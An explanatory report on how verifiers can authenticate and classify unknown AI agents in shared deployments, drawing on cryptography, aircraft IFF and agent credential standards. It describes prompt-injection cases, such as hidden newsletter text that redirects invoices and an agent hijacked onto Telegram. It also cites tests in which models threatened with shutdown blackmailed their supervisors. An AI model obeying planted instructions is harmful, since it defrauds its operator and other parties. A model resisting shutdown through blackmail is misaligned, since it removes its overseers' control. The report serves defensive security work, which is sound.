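# Authenticating and Classifying Unknown AI Agents in Shared Multi-Agent Deployments

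## What a verifier needs to know about an unknown agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software and instructions that let it act, for example by sending messages, calling other programs, placing orders or paying bills. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. In a shared deployment, agents of several operators interact on common infrastructure, such as a marketplace or a message board, and regularly meet agents they have no information about. The verifier is the party that decides whether to deal with an unknown agent, and can be another agent, a service or the platform itself. Many of the methods that computer security has used for decades to deal with unknown users and machines also work for agents. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it has processed, so the same software under the same operator can act well at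 one time and badly a few hours later.

Suppose a bicycle-frame supplier uses an AI agent to buy its materials. The agent receives an offer of aluminium tubing at eight per cent below the usual price, with half payable in advance. The sender appears to be another agent, and its message names a metals dealer the supplier has never traded with. This case is invented, but buying agents already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Australia's Gradient Institute, reports that agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within preset limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, and the framework treats agents on both sides as a near-term extension.

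### Four questions in one

"Who is this?" covers four separate questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

A verifier needs to know whether the other party is an agent or a human. A firm that has tested its purchasing agent only against human sellers does not know how the agent will perform against software. Separate entrances for humans and agents are not enough to tell them apart because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an undeclared agent can use the human entrance, and capable agents increasingly defeat the CAPTCHAs meant to stop them.

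A verifier needs to know who operates the agent. An agent has no legal personality, so if an order never arrives, the wronged party can pursue only the person or company behind the agent. Even honest operators may find it hard to document that an agent is theirs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated their agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that a program presents to gain access. A shared key shows at best that some agent of the firm sent a message.

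A verifier needs to know what model and software the agent runs. The model supplies the planning and the language. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results so that it can plan the next step. (Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the program that runs this loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold"; the wider sense includes both.) The verifier also needs to know the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. A change to the harness or the system prompt can alter what the agent does even if the model stays the same.

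The supplier wants to know what the agent will do. A model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so even a complete description of the agent's software leaves a range of possible behavior.

Published schemes divide agent identity in different ways. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the process running on a particular machine and the authority that a human has delegated. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes four verifiable dimensions, among them algorithmic and behavioural fingerprinting, and criticises earlier frameworks for treating identity as an external label that comes from third parties or reputation scores. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) sets four requirements for agents of different organisations: an identifier that a stranger can check without prior contact, trust between organisations that have no common authority,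 a checkable model and prompt, and actions that others can trace afterwards. These requirements do not predict an agent's conduct. Instead, the design limits what the agent may do and records what it did, which is a sensible substitute.

### How the answers come apart

If the metals dealer and a fraudster rent the same commercial model and install the same free harness, Otsuka and colleagues would assign both deployments the same model-level identity, however differently they behave. The system prompts might distinguish them if the fraudster's prompt contained an order to collect deposits and stall. But a careful fraudster can instruct his agent to sell tubing at a given price without mentioning that he has none. The agent then negotiates normally, and inspecting its software or behavior before payment reveals nothing wrong, because the fraud is the sale of tubing that doesn't exist.

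In the opposite case, an honest operator's agent turns hostile after the check, usually through prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions, its users' messages and the documents it reads as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Anyone who can add text to that sequence can therefore try to give the model instructions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker writes to the agent through one of its input channels, from indirect injection, where the agent retrieves a web page, document, email or tool response that contains the attacker's instructions.

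In the tubing case, the purchasing agent might check the dealer's agent and find everything in order. An hour later, the dealer's agent reads a trade newsletter containing a line of white text on a white background that tells AI agents to substitute a new bank account in all invoices. The harness passes the page to the model, the model treats the line as an instruction, and the next invoice directs the supplier's money to a thief, even though the dealer is honest and the software is unaltered. In the general pattern that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the signature on the agent's access token stays correct, the model still matches its record, and the identity system does not detect that someone else has taken control of the agent.

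Planted text of this kind is not rare on platforms that many agents use. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that documented 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. According to a separate disclosure, the platform also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after someone had vetted it as harmless. An injected instruction may also include a command for each agent to repeat it to the next, and so spread to organisations that have no dealings with the source.

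The verifier runs the same risk, because it has to read the unknown agent's reply, which may carry an injection. One precaution Reid and colleagues list is to have a second agent, with no permissions to act, paraphrase the incoming text first.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Four cryptographic tools recur in nearly every proposal for identifying agents.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, even a tiny change produces a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. A verifier with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can compare their hash with the one the developer published to detect any alteration. A hash sent by an unknown agent is much weaker evidence, since anyone can copy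 a string from a website.

A public-key signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner computes a signature *s* from a message *m* and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check whether *s* fits *m*. The check fails if someone alters the message, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The check therefore ties a message to a key, but it doesn't establish which person or firm owns the key.

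A certificate provides that second link. It is a statement by some authority, signed with the authority's private key, that a given public key belongs to a given name. The verifier must already hold the authority's public key and have reason to trust it; security engineers call this starting point a trust anchor. A certificate is one kind of credential, which is any signed statement about an agent that a verifier can check.

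An eavesdropper could still record a signed message from the dealer and send it again the next day. A nonce, a random number used only once, prevents this. The purchasing agent draws a nonce *n* and sends it to the stranger, which returns its certificate and a signature covering both *n* and the offer. The purchasing agent checks the authority's signature on the certificate, uses the certificate's public key to check the signature on the offer, and then confirms that the signed nonce is the one it just sent. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft internet standard that works on this principle. Each request carries a fresh signature over the method, the address, the time and a nonce, so a thief who captures the access token cannot use it without the private key.

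If all the checks succeed, someone with access to the dealer's private key has just answered. This is evidence about who operates the agent, but it does not show what the agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues write that such methods authenticate "the container and not the content".

### Kinds of hostile agent

A hostile agent is one that acts against the verifier or other participants. Its acts may look the same whatever the source of its intent, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that the source matters because it determines where to intervene. The paper distinguishes objectives that humans set, behaviour that emerges from the agent's training, and mixtures in which humans set the goal and the agent works out how to achieve it. It also helps a verifier to consider hijacking and impersonation, the two cases in which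 the apparent operator is innocent.

| Kind of hostile agent | In the tubing case | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious operator | A fraudster runs the agent to collect deposits | Who operates it? (if the verifier can link the operator to a bad record) |
| Hijacked agent | The dealer is honest, but planted text steers its agent | What will it do? |
| Agent with harmful aims of its own | The dealer is honest, but the model pursues something the dealer never asked for | What will it do? Sometimes also: what does it run? (if that model's behaviour is already on record) |
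| Impersonator | An outsider's agent uses the real dealer's name | Who operates it? Or, if it passes for another model: what does it run? |

The last column does not include whether the stranger is human, because humans and agents can both commit fraud. Knowing which one it is mainly helps the verifier decide which further checks make sense.

The third row has some experimental support. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite tests by the AI company Anthropic in which models, facing a simulated threat of shutdown, wrote blackmail messages to their human supervisors. The scenarios were artificial and don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary commerce, but they show that a model can act harmfully without a malicious operator or a planted instruction.

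*AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for authenticating agents without a central authority, lists two kinds of forgery. In identity forgery, an adversary presents a fake agent under a legitimate identity. In state forgery, which is less obvious, a real agent gives false or outdated information about its workload, context or capabilities. For example, the dealer's agent could be genuine and still misreport that it has stock. A thief who has copied the dealer's private key is even harder to catch, because the ordinary operator check would wrongly confirm the thief as the dealer.

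Researchers who design defences often don't distinguish agents that are hostile on arrival from agents that an attacker compromises later. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), for example, calls both malicious. That is reasonable when the aim is to keep a system working whatever its members do. But the distinction matters to a verifier deciding whether to admit an agent, because an entry check might catch an agent that is already hostile, while one compromised later will have passed it. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) allows for both kinds and also assumes that a malicious agent can adapt its behaviour to the situation. A malicious agent may also induce a benign one to carry out the harmful act, in which case the records implicate the wrong agent.

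An agent with valid credentials can still be an adversary. In *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), an evaluation of risks in agent protocols, the adversary is a legitimate participant with one credentialed agent and ordinary privileges. It steals no keys, breaks no encryption, and fills in only the fields its role normally allows. It tries to use these permitted entries to cause real consequences, such as an approval that should not have gone through.

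### When nobody controls every agent

Inside a single company, most of these questions are easy to answer because the company chose the models, wrote the system prompts, holds the logs and can switch off any agent. An agent can still be hijacked, but investigators can read both sides of a conversation.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs everything and trusts an agent because it knows where the agent came from. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as on a marketplace with terms of participation. Trust is mediated by this shared framework, which can supply identities, monitoring and dispute procedures. Open environments have no such framework, so trust exists only where it has been verified. An organisation deploying an agent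 there cannot assume that it knows a counterparty's incentives or operator, or even that the counterparty is an AI. Shared deployments span the second and third tiers, so the tubing offer means something different on a marketplace that has checked its sellers than in an open inbox.

A conversation can move from one tier to another partway through. If a stranger proposes continuing on another channel or sends a link to its own server, an agent that follows is no longer covered by the marketplace's rules. Reid and colleagues describe a version of this in which the security firm Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

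Outside a single company, agents no longer share a trust anchor. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that without one, agents cannot readily check each other's credentials, which leaves room for impersonation and man-in-the-middle attacks. If the metals dealer's certificate comes from an authority the supplier has never heard of, the supplier can still check the signature, but the result is of little use. Groups also change while they work, as unvetted agents join for a single task. Many existing safeguards assume that one overseer can collect and replay all messages, but law and confidentiality often prevent separate companies from pooling their logs.

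Ordinary misunderstandings also become harder to tell from bad faith. Two companies may both use a field called "deadline", but one means the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other means the day they arrive. The purchasing agent has no access to the dealer's configuration, so it can tell only that the goods arrived later than promised. A verifier that treats every such discrepancy as hostile will turn away honest traders, and how much harm this does depends on how many of the unknown agents are honest.

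Checking agents one at a time is also insufficient because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stress, individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Hostile agents may also cooperate, though threat models differ on whether to assume this. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* assumes that malicious agents do not collude, while *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* lets them agree on their answers in advance. A defence that works without collusion may fail against it, and in an open environment it is safer to plan for collusion because one operator can run many agents cheaply.

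Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty in an open environment as possibly adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. They see two ways to operate in such environments. One is to restrict the agent's tools and permitted actions so that it can do little damage if deceived. The other is to join voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though they judge the infrastructure for these largely immature. The bicycle supplier could take the first approach now by letting its agent collect quotes from anyone but having a human approve each advance payment to a new seller.

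## Challenge and response: from aircraft identification to AI agents

The bicycle supplier's purchasing agent uses a challenge-response protocol when it sends a nonce and waits for a signature over it. In such a protocol, the verifier sends a fresh challenge that only a party with a particular secret or property should be able to answer. Air forces were probably the first to use these protocols, according to Ross Anderson's *Protocols* (2020), a chapter of his security engineering textbook. A radar operator can see that an aircraft is approaching but not whose it is, and may have only seconds to find out. The systems used to identify it are called identify-friend-or-foe (IFF) systems.

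### How an aircraft identifies itself

Some early devices relied on a feature that anyone could copy. In 1939 the US Navy mounted metal rods on a destroyer and turned them with a motor, which made the ship's radar echo rise and fall in a recognisable rhythm. An enemy could easily have built the same thing, as noted in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of *Who Goes There* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress on friendly fire.

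Later systems made the exchange depend on a secret. In the encrypted mode of the American Mark XII system, known as Mode 4, it takes four steps:

1. A radar detects an aircraft. The interrogator, whose antenna points in the same direction as the radar's, transmits a query at 1.03 gigahertz.
2. The query consists of four timing pulses and up to 32 further pulses of encrypted data. The aircraft's transponder checks the data and ignores the query if it is invalid.
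3. If the query is valid, the transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with three pulses, which can start after any of 16 possible delays.
4. The interrogator checks the reply and matches it with the direction of the radar beam, so that the operator sees which aircraft on the screen has answered.

Anderson reduces this kind of exchange to two messages. *N* is the fresh challenge, *K* is a secret key that both sides hold, and {N}K is the result of encrypting *N* with *K*:

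```
Interrogator → Aircraft:   N
Aircraft → Interrogator:   {N}K
```

The interrogator also encrypts *N* and compares the two results. If they match, someone with the key has just answered. To conclude that the aircraft is friendly, the gun crew must also assume that every copy of the key is in working equipment in friendly hands. An air force can make that assumption reasonable because it gives keys only to aircraft on its own side. A certificate authority that serves any registered metals dealer makes no comparable judgement about the dealers, so a dealer's key indicates much less about how the dealer will behave.

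A missing reply is weaker evidence of identity than a correct one. *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the 1993 report, describes question-and-answer systems as "really just friend identifiers", because an aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder has failed. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. European Security & Defence, a military magazine, reports that the jet's faulty IFF system was partly to blame.

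How a defender should treat an aircraft that doesn't reply depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In wartime the US Navy presumes that an aircraft approaching a carrier is hostile unless it can show otherwise, since one attacker can disable the ship. Forces that defend a large area in several layers presume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, since the next layer can still stop it. It also depends on the proportion of friends. Where one side dominates the sky, most unidentified aircraft belong to it, so a missing reply hardly justifies firing. US forces therefore combine IFF replies with other identification techniques, as DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, describes in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*. The supplier's agent is in a similar position as long as many honest agents carry no credential that it recognises.

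The scheme also works only among parties that already have the equipment and the current key. A question-and-answer system becomes useful when virtually every friendly vehicle carries the equipment, which is expensive. The planned successor to the Mark XII would have required at least 17,000 sets, and the United States cancelled it in 1990, partly because of the cost. Every set also needs the current key, which Mark XII crews took from printed lists and entered mechanically. NATO's present system, Mode 5, changes its codes every few seconds, whereas Mode 4 changed them once a day. The two are incompatible, so a friendly aircraft with only Mode 4 equipment cannot answer a Mode 5 query.

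Another drawback of a key that all friends share is that an enemy who captures one set can answer as a friend until the key changes. Public-key signatures remove this weakness because the verifier needs only the public key, which is not secret. The supplier still needs a certificate for the dealer's key from an authority it trusts.

### Replay, reflection and relay

An attacker can obtain a correct reply without ever learning the key. The simplest way is a replay attack. Car remotes of the early 1990s broadcast a fixed serial number *S*, and thieves recorded it with a device called a grabber:

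```
Remote → Car:   S      (the thief records S)
Thief → Car:    S      (after the owner has left)
```

A fresh challenge defeats replay if the verifier properly checks for freshness. Anderson describes a South African electricity meter that accepted encrypted prepayment codes and checked only that each code differed from the previous one. A customer could buy two cheap codes and enter them alternately for as long as he liked.

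A reflection attack becomes possible when the same equipment both asks and answers. Suppose a fighter challenges an enemy bomber, and the bomber sends the challenge on to another fighter in the same formation:

```
Fighter → Bomber:    N
Bomber → Wingman:    N
Wingman → Bomber:    {N}K
Bomber → Fighter:    {N}K
```

One fix is to include the responder's name in the encrypted reply. The wingman's reply then contains the wingman's name, so the fighter can see that the reply did not come from the aircraft it challenged. The fighter must also recognise its own challenges in case the bomber sends one back. Two agents that authenticate each other with a shared key need the same precautions.

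In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the challenge to a genuine party somewhere else and returns that party's answer:

```
Verifier → Attacker:   N
Attacker → Friend:     N
Friend → Attacker:     {N}K
Attacker → Verifier:   {N}K
```

A fresh challenge does not stop a relay attack, because the friend is answering the verifier's current question. *Multichannel protocols to prevent relay attacks* (Stajano, Wong and Christianson, 2010) explains that encryption does not stop it either, since the attacker passes the messages on unchanged and need not understand them. Checking the responder's name also fails if the attacker claims that name from the start. The mathematician John Conway described the same trick in postal chess, where a beginner can play two grandmasters at once, copy each one's moves to the other, and get at least a draw against one of them.

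Anderson's best-known example is the "MIG-in-the-middle". In the late 1980s, South African forces were fighting in southern Angola and northern Namibia. A South African Air Force officer told Anderson some years later how Cuban pilots had got through South African air defences to bomb a camp in Namibia. Several MIG fighters waited in southern Angola until South African Impala bombers attacked a target there, then flew openly towards Namibia. When the South African defences challenged the MIGs, the MIGs relayed the challenges to Angolan air defence batteries, which transmitted them to one of the Impalas. The Impala's transponder answered, the batteries sent the answers back to the MIGs, and the defences let the MIGs pass.

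It may not have happened that way. After Anderson published the story in the first edition of his book, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency told him that the country's IFF equipment did not yet use cryptography during that war and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Any electronic deception must have been more primitive. Anderson now calls the story part of the folklore, though he says others have told him of similar tricks in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East.

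Relay attacks on civilian systems are well documented. Thieves open keyless-entry cars by placing one radio relay near the car and another near the front door of the house where the key is. Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch of Cambridge demonstrated the attack on bank cards with less than $500 worth of hardware. In their scenario, a diner puts a card into a waiter's doctored terminal to pay $20, and an accomplice uses the card's relayed responses to buy a $2,000 diamond elsewhere. Kuhn, Hancke and colleagues note in *Distance-bounding protocols* that the card terminals tolerated delays of many seconds.

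### Using the speed of light to limit distance

A relay takes time, and no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond. A verifier can therefore use the reply time to limit how far away the true responder can be. If the whole exchange takes time *t*, and the responder needs time *p* to compute its answer, the signal has spent *t* − *p* travelling there and back. With *c* for the speed of light, the distance *d* satisfies

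d ≤ c × (t − p) / 2.

Suppose processing time is negligible and a correct answer arrives within 20 milliseconds. Light travels 6,000 kilometres in that time, so someone with the key is at most 3,000 kilometres away.

A useful distance limit for a shop or a door is a few metres, and enforcing it requires precise knowledge of the processing time. Kuhn and colleagues consider a smartcard that takes one millisecond for its cryptography. With a quartz clock accurate to one part in 10,000, the processing time is uncertain by 100 nanoseconds and the distance by 15 metres. With a cheaper clock that may be wrong by a tenth, the distance is uncertain by 15 kilometres.

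Hancke and Kuhn's 2005 protocol avoids the problem by doing the slow computation beforehand. The card and the reader exchange nonces, and each uses the shared key to compute the same two rows of random-looking bits. In each of many timed rounds, the reader sends one random bit. The card immediately returns the next bit from the first row if it received a 0, or from the second row if it received a 1.

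An attacker too far away to forward each bit in time can question the card in advance with guessed bits. On average, half of his guesses will be right and give him the correct answer. In the other half he has to guess the answer, so he succeeds in three rounds out of four. Over 64 rounds with no errors allowed, his chance of success is 0.75^64, or about one in a hundred million. Drimer and Murdoch built a wired version with 64 rounds of 25 nanoseconds each, which limits the distance to 3.75 metres.

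Language models are far too slow and irregular for this. On the public guestbook of *BOTCHA*, a test for AI agents with a 30-second limit, one agent answered after 11.0 seconds and another after 12.0. If the verifier treats that difference as its uncertainty about processing time, the formula leaves the distance uncertain by about 145,000 kilometres, more than eleven times the diameter of the Earth. A detour to the opposite side of the globe and back adds about 0.13 seconds at the speed of light. Real networks are slower, but the delay would still be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between agents, and the slower agent had 18 seconds left before the time limit.

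Distance is also little help in authenticating agents, because many legitimate ones forward the text they receive. The harness runs on one machine, sends the text to a model in a provider's data centre and returns the model's answer. A hostile harness that sends the text to somebody else's agent looks the same from outside.

### What an agent can prove

In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019), two members of a NATO research group, listed "Friend or foe?" among the unsolved problems of software agents that defend military networks. They wrote that such an agent would need some way to judge whether an unknown agent it meets is trustworthy. How much challenge-response can contribute depends on what the response is supposed to prove.

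Proving possession of a key is the aircraft identification method that transfers most directly to AI agents. Proposals such as AgentDID build on it, and hardware enclaves can include the verifier's nonce in their signed reports to show that the reports are new. To relay such a proof, an attacker must get an answer from someone who holds the key.

CAPTCHAs instead test for an ability, using problems that are easy for humans and hard for computers. As *aCAPTCHA* (2026) recounts, generative models broke the text puzzles and deep learning broke the image puzzles, so current tests check for anomalies in a visitor's behaviour. The paper proposes the reverse of a CAPTCHA, a problem that an agent can solve within a time limit and a human cannot. Nobody has to enrol beforehand, which removes the greatest practical burden of IFF. The paper presents the test as a complement to identity protocols, not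 a substitute.

Several reversed CAPTCHAs are already online. Browser Use, which makes browser tools for agents, has a sign-up test called *prove you are a robot*. It picks a math word problem, writes the numbers in a randomly chosen language, and garbles the text with stray symbols and capitals. *BOTCHA* allows one second to solve fifty math problems. Engel's *Clawptcha* offers challenges such as reacting in under 100 milliseconds or computing a SHA-256 hash in under 500 milliseconds.

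Some of these tasks don't require AI. A short script can compute a hash in time, so success shows only that the visitor uses software. Garbled word problems are a better test for a language model, but a human can give them to one. The one-second limit is meant to catch people who do this, and it probably catches those who copy the text by hand, but a program that forwards the problems automatically adds only a fraction of a second.

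Failing such a test is no more conclusive than passing it. In an online discussion of Browser Use's test, *Prove you are a robot*, one user reported that the puzzle sent Google's model Gemma 4 into an endless loop, and another posted a refusal in which Anthropic's Claude Code cited its usage policy. These are anecdotes, but a strict verifier would have classified both agents as human. ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, publishes a security review of a similar test, with a warning to treat the results as advisory and not as proof of identity or security status. The supplier also can't use such a test to tell a fraudster's agent from an honest dealer's, because both can do the arithmetic.

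The supplier might therefore ask about the agent's disposition. Would it take a deposit for tubing that does not exist? What would it do with an instruction hidden in an invoice? A hostile agent needs no secret to answer. It can rent a well-behaved commercial model and forward the question *Q*:

```
Supplier → Fraudster's agent:       Q
Fraudster's agent → Benign model:   Q
Benign model → Fraudster's agent:   A
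Fraudster's agent → Supplier:       A
```

The supplier receives a sincere-looking answer *A* from a model that will take no part in the sale. The same method works against tests of ability and the multiple-choice questions researchers use to identify models. It is also easier than the older relay attacks. Stajano and colleagues distinguish "mafia fraud", where the attackers trick an honest party into answering, from "terrorist fraud", where an accomplice answers knowingly. The fraudster here doesn't have to trick or recruit anyone, and needs only an account with a company whose model answers all its customers.

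### Binding the answer to the session and to later actions

After a relay, the verifier knows that someone has the secret, but not whether that is the party it is dealing with. Stajano and colleagues propose adding a channel that attackers cannot relay. In one example, the verifier takes a banknote from the party in front of it, checks that the note is genuine, burns it, and then asks for its serial number encrypted with the shared key. The attackers can get a banknote from the real key holder only by running the same exchange with him, and his note will have a different number. Agents on a message board have no equivalent of the banknote, because they exchange text, which anyone can copy perfectly. The content of the answer therefore has to link the secret to the party the verifier is dealing with.

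This works well with keys, because the dealer's signature can cover the names of both parties, the nonce, the session and the full offer. Suppose a fraudster poses as the dealer to the supplier and contacts the real dealer under his own name to get the nonce signed. The signed answer is addressed to the fraudster, so the supplier rejects it. If he poses as the supplier to the dealer instead, the dealer signs a genuine offer to the supplier that contains the dealer's own bank account. The fraudster can deliver or withhold that offer but cannot change it.

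The signed message must also include the signature's purpose. Anderson describes a pornographic website that asks a visitor to sign a random-looking string as proof of age. The string actually authorises an order for gold coins that the site's owners have just placed in the visitor's name. An agent that uses one key both to log in to websites and to sign orders can be tricked in the same way.

Banks already tie a customer's response to the transaction it authorizes. Before Anderson can pay a new recipient, his banks make him compute a code from the last four digits of the recipient's account number. They use only four digits because customers mistype longer strings. Software doesn't have this problem, so an agent could sign the whole invoice.

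Binding does much less to establish an agent's ability and disposition. The supplier can require the key that signed the test answers to sign every later message too, which shows that one key holder is responsible for both. But that key holder can still send the tests to one model and the business messages to another. To rule this out, the supplier needs evidence of which software produced each message, which attestation is meant to provide. Alternatively, the supplier can skip separate test questions and judge the agent by the offer and the invoice. Even perfect binding does not prevent a hijacking like the one through the trade newsletter.

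### The risk of asking

An IFF query is a radio transmission, so it can reveal the interrogator to the enemy, and a reply can reveal the aircraft that answers. In January 1944, decrypted German messages showed that the Germans were tracking British and American bombers at twice the normal radar range by triggering the bombers' transponders. Mode 4 encrypts the query so that transponders answer only friendly interrogators. Even so, *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* reports that several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment they had switched off their Mark XII sets over enemy territory in Vietnam, which left their aircraft unable to answer friendly queries.

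For an agent, the greater danger is in the reply, because written text can contain new instructions for the interrogator (prompt injection), while three radio pulses can only be right or wrong. For example, the fraudster's agent could answer a question about deposits correctly and add that the buyer's finance department has already approved the payment.

A verifier can reduce this risk by checking answers without its language model. In *agentproof-ai*, a software package for reversed CAPTCHAs, the server keeps a private copy of the data it needs for verification. The client returns its answer in a fixed format, and a program on the server checks it. This works well for answers that are numbers or signatures. Open questions about conduct seem to reveal the most about intent, but they also expose the verifier to the most risk because a model or a human usually has to read the answers.

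The agent that answers takes a similar risk. The *BOTCHA* guestbook directs it to fetch instructions from an unfamiliar server, ignore the decoys among them, and write and run a program. An agent that does this for any stranger is following the kind of instructions an attacker would plant. A more cautious agent might refuse and fail, so a platform that admits only agents that pass may end up with those easiest to hijack.

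## Signed credentials for agents

Before a verifier can check a signature, it has to find the right public key and decide whose claim about the key's owner to trust. The main schemes for agents handle these two problems differently.

### One signed request from start to finish

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that automated visitors to a website use to sign their requests. Many websites recognise such visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent string, in which the visitor names its software. But anyone can put another company's name in that string, and a rented cloud address may carry the reputation of an earlier customer. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature that a website can check without earlier contact with the visitor. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

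Suppose the bicycle supplier owns the domain frames.example, and its purchasing agent requests the price list from the metals dealer's site, metals.example. The dealer's web server is the verifier.

1. The supplier creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, the key directory, at a fixed path on frames.example.
2. The agent's harness writes the request, signs selected parts of it with the private key, and adds three lines about the signature.
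3. The dealer's server reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from frames.example. It picks the key whose hash matches the one in the request.
4. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are in order, it attributes the visit to the directory's address and applies whatever rule the dealer has set for that visitor. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

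In simplified notation, the request looks like this:

```
GET /prices/tubing
Host:             metals.example
Signature-Agent:  frames.example
Signature-Input:  covers method, host, path and Signature-Agent;
                  created 10:00, expires 10:05, key NFcW...
Signature:        (the signature itself)
```

The server must store each key with the address where it found the key. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key on his own domain, get the server to store it, and then use it to sign a request that names frames.example. The server would recognise the key and attribute the request to the supplier without checking the supplier's directory.

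The supplier can replace its key without losing its reputation, because the directory's address is the identifier and the key is only used to check it. Using an address as the identifier also lets a dishonest visitor abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest visitors who want websites to recognise them. They also state that a website cannot determine from a valid signature who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

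A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. The draft requires it to cover only the host and the Signature-Agent line, and anyone who obtains such a minimal signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. The supplier's agent is better protected because its signature also covers the method and the path. If the agent submits an order form, the signature should also cover a hash of the form's contents, or it will remain valid after someone changes the quantity. The protocol doesn't require a nonce, though a website can ask for one.

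Web Bot Auth is still unfinished. It is being developed by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's draft of 1 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, but the September draft had not reached that stage. Individual contributors have proposed additions, including *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which defines a file with further details about a visitor. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way for a site to admit wanted bots and limit their request rates without linking a request to a particular sender.

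The charter covers websites that mainly serve humans. It excludes interfaces between agents, authentication of the end user, and reputation. The supplier's agent could therefore sign its web request for the dealer's price list, but the group's work does not cover the tubing offer that one agent sends to another.

### Other credentials and who vouches for them

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced for communication between agents, uses agent cards, which are files where operators describe an agent's skills and how to reach it. The operator can sign the card, and anyone with the operator's public key can then detect alterations. Nobody else has to vouch for the contents. If the metals dealer promises delivery in two days on its card, a valid signature shows that the holder of the dealer's key made the promise. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves decisions about identity and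 authorisation to other protocols.

Agents that choose partners by reading their cards are also easy to mislead. *AgentDID* cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs, in which a malicious agent could use false claims in its card to attract most of the tasks without breaking any authentication. Signing the card would not have prevented this, because a signature protects a card from alteration but doesn't verify its claims.

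SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) identifies running processes, called workloads. The organisation that runs a workload usually also runs the authority that certifies its identity. When a process asks for an identity, the authority checks the process's properties and issues a short-lived certificate or signed token. A company with a thousand copies of one purchasing agent can use this to find out which copy placed an order. In their comparison, Otsuka and colleagues rated only this family of standards as production-ready. SPIFFE is most useful inside a company, because an outsider must first decide to trust the company's authority.

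Amazon Web Services (AWS) has extended the approach to agents. A preview lets customers distinguish between agents that share an AWS access role, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. AWS assigns each workload an identity based on information from the service that runs it. The workload can present a SPIFFE-compliant token or certificate to outside services, and the customer can trace actions to it in AWS's logs. The preview supports AWS's managed Kubernetes service and Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. An outside service that accepts these credentials relies on AWS to identify the workload, which is weaker evidence than hardware evidence of the exact software running.

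A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates without a central registrar. It points to a public document, often anchored on a blockchain, that lists the owner's public keys. On its own, a DID shows only that the same key holder has returned. Verifiable credentials add statements by other parties. An issuer signs a claim about the DID, such as "this agent runs model M", and the agent presents the claim with its own fresh signature. The verifier still needs a list of issuers it trusts, so decentralisation does not solve the problem of the missing trust anchor.

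### AgentDID and the check of an agent's current state

*AgentDID* combines these tools into a protocol with four roles. The controller creates an agent's keys and registers its DID on the Ethereum blockchain. The issuer checks claims about the agent and signs credentials. The holder is the agent trying to prove its identity, and the verifier is the agent that questions it.

The controller creates an operational key pair and an administrative key pair. The agent signs its everyday messages with the operational key, but changing the DID document requires the administrative key. If someone steals the operational key, the controller can therefore replace it and keep the same identity.

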